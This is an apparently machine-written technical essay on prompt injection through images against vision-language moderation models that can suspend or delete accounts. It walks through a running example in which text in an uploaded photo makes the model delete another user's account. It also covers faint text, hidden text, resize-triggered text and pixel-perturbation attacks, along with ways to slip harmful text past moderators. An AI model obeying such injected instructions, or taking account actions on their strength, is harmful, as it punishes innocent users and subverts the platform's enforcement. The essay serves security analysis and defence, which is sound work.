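# Prompt injection through images against content moderation models that can delete accounts

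## A content moderation model that can act on accounts

Content moderation means checking users' posts against an online service's rules and acting on posts that break them, by attaching a warning, removing the post, or suspending the account. Some services now use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text, for part of this work. A moderation model is a vision-language model that judges posts against the service's rules. Its judgment on one post, such as "allowed" or "violates rule 4", is called a verdict.

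A content moderation model that can act on accounts has to read text in images, because a threat on a photographed poster is still a threat. But an uploader can also put instructions to the model in an image. If the model follows them, a person with no authority over the platform has controlled its software. When the model can suspend or delete accounts, that image can make another person lose their account, whereas a model that only sorts posts would just apply a wrong label.

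### Rules and post go in, a verdict comes out

This way of moderating is usually called policy-as-prompt, a term from *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify. The platform writes its rules in ordinary language and puts them into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. The post to be judged follows the rules. Nobody has to train the model on the rules, so the platform can change one by editing a sentence.

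Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have published a template. As Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set it out, the prompt q consists of three pieces joined end to end, a task instruction I, a policy P and the content C:

q = concat(I; P; C)

The model works through the policy step by step and finishes with a short record in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The record holds an answer to each policy question and a conclusion. Software then counts the post as violating if the model's probability of a violation is at least a threshold τ. The platform uses test data to choose τ, based on how many false alarms it will accept in exchange for fewer missed violations.

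Meta's template fills the content slot with the picture and the author's username, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Nearly all of that is untrusted content, meaning input that someone other than the platform wrote or could have altered, and it is in the same prompt as the rules.

The simplest of the older tools is hash matching. The platform keeps a database of fingerprints of images it has already banned and checks each upload's fingerprint against it. Palla and colleagues describe this first generation of tools as good at exact matches and easy to evade with minor alterations. A trained classifier is more flexible. People label thousands of examples, and training adjusts the classifier until it reproduces their labels on new posts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it infers the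 policy from the examples, so the platform has to retrain it when the policy changes.

The important security difference between these tools is what each can do with words. An attacker can evade a hash match or push a classifier to the wrong score, but those tools can only produce a match or a score. They process a sentence in the picture that asks for an account's deletion as more pixels. Policy-as-prompt has the post read by a model that is useful because it follows instructions in plain language.

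Older moderation tools are still in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, much like Meta's template. However, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes it as a text classifier, so it does not moderate images. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that it is too slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review by its own internal version. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* shows customers how to use Gemini to moderate text, images, video and audio. The customer's policy serves as the instruction, and Gemini returns a verdict in JSON. The same guide warns against using Gemini to detect child sexual abuse imagery and points to a separate toolkit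 for that.

The newer method is attractive because it can catch many more violations. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several vision-language models on real posts with images from the social network Bluesky. The models judged the posts using Bluesky's rules, and the researchers also labelled them by hand. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for the moderation system Bluesky runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that get flagged). Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in that sample but caught only 12% of violations. Gemini caught 67%, but 45% of its flags were wrong.

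That last figure would worry anyone about to let the model delete accounts, but the comparison rests on fewer than thirty posts, because violations made up only 2.7% of the random sample. The test also used posts as they came from the network, so it measures how well the model judges ordinary users, not how it would handle an image made to mislead it.

### What platforms have disclosed

According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky uses automated software from the vendor Hive to assign six labels, mostly for sexual and graphic material, and human moderators to assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

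Meta has moved further towards language models, or at least more is known about its move. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were based on large language models. By June the Financial Times had reported that such models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta was aiming for more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of that report disagree about when the first half was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації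 штучним інтелектом* says 2026. The Decoder adds that Meta had been using Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations, based on internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no explanation of what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered, and no independent check of the results. Meta employees gave the Guardian a much more negative account in November. According to Harrison Dupré's summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), they said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up.

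Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), however, write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that cost, bias and weak performance outside English have kept such models from wide independent use. This is hard to reconcile with the reports from Meta unless "independent" means without human involvement, since Meta keeps people for appeals and its hardest decisions. *UNIVID* (2026) presents a vision-language model that captions videos and is the core of one platform's moderation system. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a compact model that applies an operator's own policies to images, documents and screenshots.

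It is unclear how much these models may do on their own. The model in Liu and colleagues' paper outputs a JSON verdict and takes no further action. Meta did not say in its March announcement whether its enforcement model can disable an account. It said people would keep a key role in decisions such as appeals of disabled accounts, but an appeal begins only after the account has been disabled. In the same announcement, Meta described a separate support assistant that resets passwords and updates profile settings for people who ask. A very large platform therefore already uses language models that can act on accounts, though for support rather than moderation.

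### From verdict to tool call

In the simplest design, the model only produces a verdict. Ordinary code reads the verdict and applies a fixed rule, such as hiding the post if the record is marked "violation", so the model doesn't choose the action.

A content moderation model can act on accounts through tool calls. A tool call is structured output that requests an action from software, such as suspending an account. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt, with each tool's name, a short description and the arguments it needs, such as which account to suspend. When the model outputs a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Only the program has direct access to the account database.

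Models can learn to use tools from examples or from instructions in the prompt. In either case, the model works out which tool to call, when, and with what arguments, according to the survey of earlier work in *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). This is convenient for a moderation team because the model can look up a post, choose between a label and a suspension, and close the case without waiting for anyone. But anything that influences the model's output can also influence which action it takes and against which account.

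### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is input text that makes a model follow an instruction its operator did not give. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was given a passage to translate that contained an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt instead. The model printed the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter that May, but his post made it the standard term.

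Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on web databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting a username into it. An attacker can then register a username that ends the intended command and starts a new one that deletes a table. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a username as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

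Goodside's examples are direct prompt injection because the attacker types the text into the model's input. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the conversation and instead puts the text in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the person browsing, could take over the Bing Chat assistant when it read the page.

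One of the delivery routes in their paper closely resembles moderation. An attacker can send an email to an automated spam detector, which has to read the message to judge it. A moderation model also has to read what strangers submit, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a model to find the text, as they would after planting it on a website.

A May 2023 revision of the same paper added that attackers could also hide prompts in images, and gave an example. Public demonstrations multiplied that October, after OpenAI let users upload pictures to GPT-4. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected several. One was a white picture with black text that told the model to stop describing the picture and greet the user, which it did. In another, the security researcher Johann Rehberger put instructions in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles and got the model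 to send a summary of the user's private conversation to a server he controlled.

Goodside used a square that looked blank but contained off-white text on a white background. When he asked what the picture said, the model replied that it did not know and advertised a sale at a cosmetics chain, as the hidden text instructed. A human reviewer would have seen nothing to report. These demonstrations are three years old and used a model that has since been replaced, so they show that a model can be instructed through an image but are weak evidence of how often this works today. An image-borne instruction is an instruction to the model written or hidden in an image, whether or not a person can see it.

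### The running example

Suppose an image service with an ordinary design has one moderation model and gives it four tools, which let it read posts, label posts, suspend accounts, and delete accounts.

In a normal case, user A uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach. The service's software starts the model with the rules, descriptions of the four tools and the new post's number. The model calls the tool for reading a post, and the software adds the picture, the caption and A's username to the model's input. The model compares them with the rules, finds no violation, and calls the labelling tool with the label "allowed". The software stores the label and the run ends. If the picture had advertised stolen bank cards, and the rules prescribed suspension for that, the model would have called the suspension tool on A's account.

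The next day A uploads another beach photograph. In text across the sand, A asks the model to delete user B's account. The run starts as before, and the model reads the post. Its input now contains the platform's rules followed by A's request. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it next calls the deletion tool with B's username.

The software checks that the call has the right form and that the moderation model has permission to delete accounts. Both checks pass, so the software deletes B's account, although B has broken no rule and may not have posted in weeks. The model may then label A's photograph "allowed" and finish normally.

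A used the upload button, knew B's public username, and had no password except A's own. Every component after the model worked as designed. The log records a deletion by a program authorized to delete accounts, which looks like routine enforcement unless someone connects it to the photograph the model was reading at the time.

### What the service must guarantee, and against whom

The image service failed to preserve integrity, the property that untrusted parties cannot cause unauthorised changes. Here, integrity means that nothing a user uploads may cause an account action that the rules do not call for.

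The last clause of that sentence matters because uploads are supposed to cause account actions. If A advertises stolen cards and the upload gets the account suspended, the system has worked correctly. A service can't meet the requirement by cutting every connection between posts and penalties unless it gives up automatic enforcement. It has to allow the influence the rules prescribe and block any other, even though both can arrive in the same image.

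Read strictly, the requirement also rules out mistakes that no attacker caused, such as suspending someone over a holiday photograph that the model misjudged. No human or automated classifier will meet that standard. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for security anyway, because a system that errs on one post in a thousand works well only until someone learns to produce such posts on demand and include the victim's name in them.

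Attackers may exploit the same weakness for different goals. Deleting someone else's account, as in the running example, is the most damaging and requires the most permissive design. The model must have a tool that acts on accounts, and the tool must accept an account unrelated to the post under review. Without both, this attack fails no matter how readily the model follows injected instructions.

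An attacker needs much less to get a violating post approved. They only have to change the verdict on their own upload to "allowed", so even a moderation model with no tools is exposed. People have evaded moderation for as long as it has existed, and Neumann and colleagues list prompt injection among the well-known methods. The integrity requirement as worded above doesn't cover this goal, because the attacker prevents an action instead of causing one. A service could therefore block every injected deletion and still approve any post that contains the right sentence.

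The remaining goal is to get an innocent post punished, which requires getting words into the input while the model judges somebody else. The attacker can make a picture that other people will want to repost and put an instruction in it that most of them won't notice. Each reposter then submits it under their own name. If the template also shows the model an account's recent posts, as Meta's does, a picture reposted last week could affect the judgment of a harmless picture today. If the model returns "violates rule 4" and suspends the reposter, the call identifies the author of the post under review and gives a rule as the reason, just as a correct suspension would.

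## How text in an image reaches the model

In the running example, user A places text across the sand of a beach photograph asking for user B's account to be deleted. The image service stores this request only as darker and lighter pixels. The moderation model can still follow it because the model converts images into the same kind of numbers it uses for words.

### From the file to the language model

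An uploaded image is a compressed file, such as a JPEG. Software decodes it into a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. The model usually receives nothing else from the file. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude receives no metadata from an image. OpenAI likewise tells developers that its models don't process metadata or original file names. An instruction in a photograph's description field therefore reaches these models only if the platform copies it into the prompt. Claude also uses only the first frame of an animated image, so a moderation model built on it would miss a threat in a later frame unless the platform sent the frames separately.

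Software then often shrinks the picture by an amount that depends on the model and its settings. A picture the size of a 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) might contain letters 40 pixels tall. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, so the letters shrink to about 27 pixels. Older Claude models receive a copy of 1,456 by 819 pixels, with letters about 15 pixels tall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps the picture at full size by default, but its low-detail setting shrinks it to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves the letters about 5 pixels tall.

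A platform saves money by choosing the smaller copies. At Anthropic's listed price for Claude Opus 5.5, processing a thousand 4K pictures costs about $19.14, while processing a thousand pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels costs about $5.18. A service that checks a million pictures a day would save roughly $14,000 daily by using the smaller size.

Next, the software cuts the picture into square patches, 28 pixels on a side for Claude and 32 for recent OpenAI models. A 1,000-by-1,000 picture gives Claude 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches. The remaining steps are easiest to follow in the notation of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, who describe the typical design:

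t = f_vis(x)

v = f_w(t)

e = [v; p]

Here x is the picture. The vision encoder f_vis, a neural network trained on images, turns it into t, a list of vectors (rows of numbers) that represent its content. The projection f_w, a trained conversion step, turns t into v, a list of vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The prompt's text, which includes the platform's rules, becomes the vectors p. The software joins v and p end to end into one list, e, so the language model receives the rules and the writing in the sand as parts of the same input. It computes its answer from e, one piece of a word at a time.

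Many services screen a language model's input with a text filter, a program that searches for suspicious phrases. The filter has no text to search at any of these steps, because the file is compressed data, the decoded and resized pictures are grids of colour values, and the patches are converted directly into vectors. It could find an instruction in the file's metadata, but an instruction there wouldn't have reached the model anyway. The first text produced from A's photograph is the model's own output, which in the running example may already be the call to the deletion tool.

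### Adding a transcript

Some systems instead use a separate program for optical character recognition (OCR), which finds letters in a picture and returns them as text. The platform then pastes this transcript into the prompt, with or without the picture. A's request is therefore already text when it reaches the model, so a filter can at least inspect it beforehand.

However, the transcript also turns A's words into typed text, which some models obey more readily than text in a picture. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, once as typed text and once as black letters on a white picture with an instruction to do what the picture asked. They measured the attack success rate, which here is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed requests but at most 7.7% of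 the pictures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.6% and 21.6%. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, complied about equally often with both. The study tested attempts to get forbidden answers, not to steer a moderator, but its results are a reason not to assume that a transcript is harmless just because a filter can read it.

When a system sends the model both an image and its OCR transcript, the transcript may not match what the model reads in the image. The OCR program may work on the full-size upload while the model gets a smaller copy, or it may miss handwriting that the model can read. The filter checks only the text that the OCR program found. PDFs can also reach a model as both text and image. For several of Gemini's resolution settings, Google lists a fixed number of image tokens for a PDF "+ Native Text", meaning that the model gets the text stored in the file along with the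 picture of the page. The stored text may differ from what a person sees on the page, so a platform that accepts PDFs has to check both.

### What a person looking at the post would notice

Visible writing, like A's, is the easiest kind of instruction to put in an image and the easiest for a person to spot. Other users might report it, but they are more likely to take it for a joke. If the model acts within seconds of the upload, someone noticing the request later won't protect B.

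An attacker can make text hard to see, without changing its letters, by making it faint or tiny. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested faint text on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Llava-Next-72B had to pick the animal's breed from four choices, and each photograph contained faint text with an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The model gave that answer for up to 37.6% of the photographs at the faintest of three levels, where Zhu considered the text really hard to notice, and for 76.6% at the strongest. The model is now old, and naming a breed is much less consequential than suspending an account, but the results add a measured rate to Goodside's single example of off-white text.

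An image can also steer a model without containing any text. An attacker who has a copy of an open model can calculate how to change each pixel slightly to make a chosen answer more likely, apply those changes, and repeat. The finished picture looks unaltered, and neither an OCR program nor a person looking for hidden text will find any.

It is less clear how well this works on a model the attacker has no copy of. Yang and colleagues optimised pictures on public models and tested them on models whose internals the attacker could not access. Those models carried out the attacker's chosen task in 66.36% of attempts. Zhu optimised pictures on a smaller relative of Llava-Next-72B, and the larger model never gave the attacker's answer in more than 12.6% of cases. Faint text did far better on the same photographs. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the exact prompt that accompanies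 the picture. An outsider rarely knows a platform's full moderation prompt, so the 66.36% figure is probably too high for moderation. For now, I expect an attacker on a moderated platform to start with text in the image.

### Text that appears only after resizing

A picture can also look clean at full size but contain a readable instruction once software has shrunk it. Halving a picture's width and height means replacing every four pixels with one. Some methods copy one of the four and drop the rest. Others take a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, but with weights so uneven that a few pixels largely determine the result. An attacker who knows the method can therefore alter only those pixels that most affect the smaller copy. The altered pixels are scattered thinly over the original, where they look like grain, but they form letters in the smaller copy.

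The idea predates vision-language models. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) trace it to 2019 work by Xiao and colleagues, who used it to fool image classifiers, and to a 2020 analysis of its causes by Quiring and colleagues.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits applied it to prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* explains the cause with a patterned ribbon that moves past someone who grabs samples at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the person grabs, the samples add up to a different pattern from the one on the ribbon. Engineers call this aliasing. The company's researchers first sent test patterns through each product to work out which shrinking method it used, and then built pictures to match. The attack worked on:

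- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent product from another company

In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. The model received a smaller copy, which the program did not show the user. That copy contained instructions, and the model followed them by using Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Nobody had to approve the transfer because the researchers had used the default Zapier configuration, which included trust=True, a setting that approves every tool call without asking the user.

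The attack needed both the hidden text and automatic approval. With confirmation switched on, the user would at least have seen a request to send calendar data after uploading an unrelated picture. Trail of Bits had to rely on a setting to avoid that confirmation step, but a moderation model with a deletion tool normally runs without one, because platforms automate enforcement to avoid asking a person each time.

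The mismatch also makes later investigation harder. A reviewer sees the full-size upload, which contains no instruction, and can't explain the deletion. Vertex AI Studio had this problem in Trail of Bits' tests because it displayed the original image while the model worked from the shrunken copy. A platform can avoid the problem by saving the exact copy it sent to the model. If the provider shrinks the image, the platform has to be able to repeat the resizing. Anthropic publishes code that calculates the exact size to which Claude resizes an image, though attackers can read it too.

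Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. This has become easier because Anthropic now lets developers choose to have oversized pictures rejected rather than resized, and GPT-6 Astra's default setting resizes only extremely large pictures. But neither option helps if a platform shrinks pictures itself to save money before sending them to the provider.

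It is hard to say how much of this threat remains with newer models. Zeeshan and Satti report that their version of the attack succeeded in 87% to 91% of trials against Gemini 2.5 Flash, including trials where the model had to approve or reject something. I give this result little weight because they used one model and 20 pictures, and their abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with less alarming results. The test used 300 generated scenes of textures, such as foliage or woven cloth, whose broad pattern of light and dark forms an instruction. An attempt succeeded if a model reported the instruction from a small copy but not from the 512-by-512 original. Across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 58.75%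 of attempts succeeded with 64-by-64-pixel copies, though few platforms would judge posts from copies that small. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336.

However, this doesn't limit the attack that Trail of Bits used. Zhao and colleagues hid large, coarse letter shapes, which work without knowledge of the shrinking method but only when the shrunken copy is very small. Trail of Bits targeted the pixels to which each product's method gave the most weight, so its attack depends on the method and on how much the picture shrinks, rather than on a very small final size.

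Zhao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary image processing removes the hidden text. Blurring, compression and three other treatments left the attack's success rate between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without them. A more effective defence compared the picture at several sizes and rejected it if text appeared only in the small copies. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attackers had adapted to it once. It rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests, but it requires reading every picture ten times.

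### Harmful text that the model misses

For some tasks, stopping the model from reading text in images would work as a way to close all these channels. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents a vision encoder that takes its own instructions. When instructed to ignore text and name the object, it misnamed objects with misleading labels much less often.

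A moderation model can't use this remedy because it has to read image text. People put threats and slurs into pictures, often because they expect software to read pictures less well than typed posts, and current evidence suggests they are right.

Li, Ma and colleagues measured this failure in *Making MLLMs Blind* (April 2026) with a benchmark called SmuggleBench. It contains 1,700 images with harmful text that people can read but models may miss. The researchers collected 1,100 from the web and generated the other 600, keeping only images whose text at least two of three annotators could read unambiguously. Each model had to transcribe the text, then judge whether the image was safe.

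The benchmark uses two metrics. The attack success rate is the share of images that the model classified as safe. The text extraction rate is the share for which the model's response contained every character of the harmful text, in any order. A long response can pass this test by accident, so the extraction rates may be too high.

| Technique | GPT-5: called safe | GPT-5: text extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: called safe | Gemini 2.5 Pro: text extracted |
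|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 98.0% | 18.2% | 80.0% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 98.9% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Low contrast | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Handwriting | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Artistic or distorted lettering | 100.0% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
| Letters formed by generated scenery | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Harmful text among much other text | 98.0% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
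| Text disguised as an everyday object | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Text split across a visual puzzle | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Overall | 98.6% | 21.6% | 84.5% | 36.5% |

The six models that Li and colleagues tested each extracted the text from only 3% to 9% of low-contrast images. An attacker would use the same kind of text for a faint instruction. GPT-5 also often failed to flag violations in text that it did extract. It extracted 58% of the texts disguised as everyday objects, such as a stamp or a receipt, but called 99% of those images safe.

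GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their makers have replaced both. A newer paper, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), tested only whether people and models could read text in images. The researchers made 300 images in which thin outlines spell one text and soft shading in the same place spells another. Ten people read both texts correctly in 96.0% of the full-size images. The researchers also tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. When the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to find them, the models read the outlined one in at least 94% of images and the shaded one in at most 1%.

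This test shows that fairly recent models can miss text that almost anyone can read. It covers a single typeface, leaves out the largest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and does not involve moderation. Someone could use such a typeface to show a slur to people and a harmless phrase to the moderation model.

### Whether better reading lets in more instructions

Platforms therefore seem to face a trade-off. A model that gets better at reading faint or disguised text will miss less abuse, but it will also pick up instructions that earlier models could not read. This argument combines results from several experiments, because none of the experiments here improved one model's reading and then measured both effects.

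When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the two-text images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases. A platform could therefore catch such text by giving its model a small copy along with the full picture. The small copy would probably also reveal the large letters in many of SmuggleBench's generated scenes, where the models register the texture but miss the letters. But the hidden instructions of Zhao and colleagues became readable at 64 pixels too, so a platform that added the small copy to catch more abuse would also be giving its model such instructions.

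Balakrishnan and colleagues provide more direct support, because they varied how readable the letters were and kept the requests the same. With letters 6 pixels tall, GPT-4o complied with 0.3% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1.2%. At 10 pixels, the rates were 6.4% and 21.6%. Heavily blurring larger letters reduced Claude's compliance rate from 18.0% to 0.7%. Up to a point, making text easier to read also makes the model more likely to follow instructions in it.

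Beyond that point, better reading made little difference to compliance, which levelled off at letter sizes of 10 to 12 pixels and was no higher at 28. If a model already reads ordinary print well, improving its reading further makes it little more vulnerable to instructions in ordinary print. The added risk comes from text that it previously missed, which human reviewers are also likely to miss.

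The trade-off is also loose, because a model can catch more abuse without reading text much better. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of their harmful images, plus some harmless ones, and tested it on the other half. The share of harmful images it classified as safe fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, while text extraction rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. They infer that the model had mostly learned to recognize how such images look, not what they contain. It also wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless images, up from 1.6%. That would be far too many for automatic suspensions, though it might be tolerable for deciding which posts a person should review.

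A model can also read an instruction without following it. In Zhu's preliminary tests, open models with up to 32 billion parameters transcribed the text in a picture correctly but did not follow its instructions, while several larger models did. Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures on web pages that a model was operating. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases. It took a relevant action in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for the comparison pictures. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that compliance varied widely between models even when the letters were clearly legible. With text at 20 pixels, GPT-4o complied with 7.7% of the requests and Mistral Large 3 with 73.8%.

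## Why the model may obey text it was asked to judge, and how often it does

A model that can read A's request in the sand may still ignore it. Whether it does depends on its training, because nothing in how it computes an answer forces it to treat the platform's rules differently from the writing in a stranger's photograph. Researchers have found that models follow such writing anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they tested and how they counted.

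### Rules and picture enter one computation

From the joint list of picture and rule vectors, the moderation model computes a probability for every piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one piece, adds it to the list and runs the model again, until the output is complete. Yang and colleagues write the probability of a whole output y, made of n pieces, as a product:

P(y | p, x) = P(y₁ | p, x) × P(y₂ | y₁, p, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, p, x)

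Here p is the text of the prompt, including the rules, x is the picture, and the vertical bar means "given". Both p and x come after the bar in every factor, so either can shift every probability, and the formula has no term for who supplied each. The model generates tool calls the same way as any other output, so the probability that it writes a call to the deletion tool with B's username also depends on both the rules and the picture.

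The platform wants some of this dependence, because a picture that breaks the rules should make a penalty for its uploader more likely. But the request in the sand should leave the probability of a call that deletes B at practically zero. The picture affects P(y | p, x) in both cases, and the model has to learn from examples to tell them apart by the picture's meaning. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make good example outputs more probable, but it doesn't add a rule that the computation can't break.

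Developers mark which parts of a prompt are the operator's instructions and which are the user's material. Image vectors also come from a different component than word vectors, so a model could learn to tell typed rules from rules shown in an image. Some models may already use that difference. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with harmful requests in images than with typed ones. But a marker is just another part of the input, and the model may give it a lot of weight or very little. General-purpose models are also trained to follow instructions in images, because they have to serve users who, for example, photograph a worksheet and ask for help with it.

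*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a label that nobody can forge could solve the problem in text-only models. An ordinary model gives a word the same starting vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, and has to infer the word's role from context. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of everything the software knows to be data. The same word then has a different vector in each role, and an attacker can't undo the rotation by changing the text.

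With the rotation, the average attack success rate on four tests of injected text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The comparison models had the same training, along with text markers and a prompt identifying which part was data. Even with a reliable label on every word, the models still followed many of the injected instructions. The label is available to the model's later layers, but they are not forced to use it.

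### Why the database remedy does not carry over

In 2022, Willison hoped that language models would get something like the prepared statement, which is the fix for SQL injection. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "delete the account whose name is ___", and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names it has stored. If somebody registers under a name that contains a deletion command, the database looks for an account with that name instead of running the command.

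This works for every name, including names no tester thought of, because the name arrives after the last step at which it could become a command. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points to a similar protection in hardware. Processors let software mark regions of memory as not executable, and the major operating systems have used this for more than 20 years.

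The comparison between SQL and language models is imperfect, partly because English has no grammar like SQL's that settles which characters form a command. "Delete user B" is an instruction when the platform writes it, evidence when it appears in a post organising harassment of B, and a quotation when B posts a screenshot to complain.

A more serious difference is that automatic moderation is supposed to let the content affect which command runs, so the model has to interpret the picture. A prepared statement is secure because it prevents the inserted value from affecting that choice, and the database never has to interpret a value such as a name.

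Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop an uploader from lying. Prepared statements have the same limit, since they don't stop anyone from registering under a false name, but a false name in a database rarely gets someone else punished. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) measured how false statements affect models that watch surgical video. They asked four models questions about 100 clips, such as whether a clip showed bleeding or a forgotten sponge. The text they overlaid on the video made false claims, such as that no bleeding had been detected, but gave no orders.

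When the text stayed on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high's fell from 65% to 24%. A false notice of "no bleeding" reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on bleeding clips from 100% to 42%, and a false notice of bleeding reduced its accuracy on clips without any from 70% to 3%. Each bleeding test used only ten clips, so the figures are rough, but the drops are too large to be noise.

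For a moderation service, the first direction corresponds to a violating post falsely captioned as harmless, and the second to an innocent person's repost of a picture falsely captioned as breaking a rule. A model could treat both captions strictly as data and still return the wrong verdict.

### A measure of separation

The 2024 study by Zverev and colleagues gives the missing separation a definition. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, the instructions s and the data d. They then take a short extra task x, which they call a probe, and put it once with the data and once with the instructions:

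sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

The plus sign means joining two texts, D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that pastes its two inputs together scores 0 because it gives the same outputs both times. The score is high if the model carries out the probe only when the probe is in the instructions, since the outputs then differ greatly.

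Nobody can calculate this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes whose answer is a word that would hardly appear otherwise. In one example, the model is asked to judge the sentiment of a passage about a company's new product, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question it was only meant to analyse. The practical score is the percentage of probes that the model does not carry out when they are in the data, counting only those it carries out when they are among the instructions.

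Nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B) on 9,160 such examples. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered roughly four out of five questions that it should have treated as material. A prompt that marked off the data and told the model never to follow instructions in it raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but it still answered hundreds of the questions. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to write much of the test set.

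Larger models in the same family tended to do worse. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, well above GPT-4, and the older Llama 2 outscored Llama 3. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models skip the probe because they struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger models do both.

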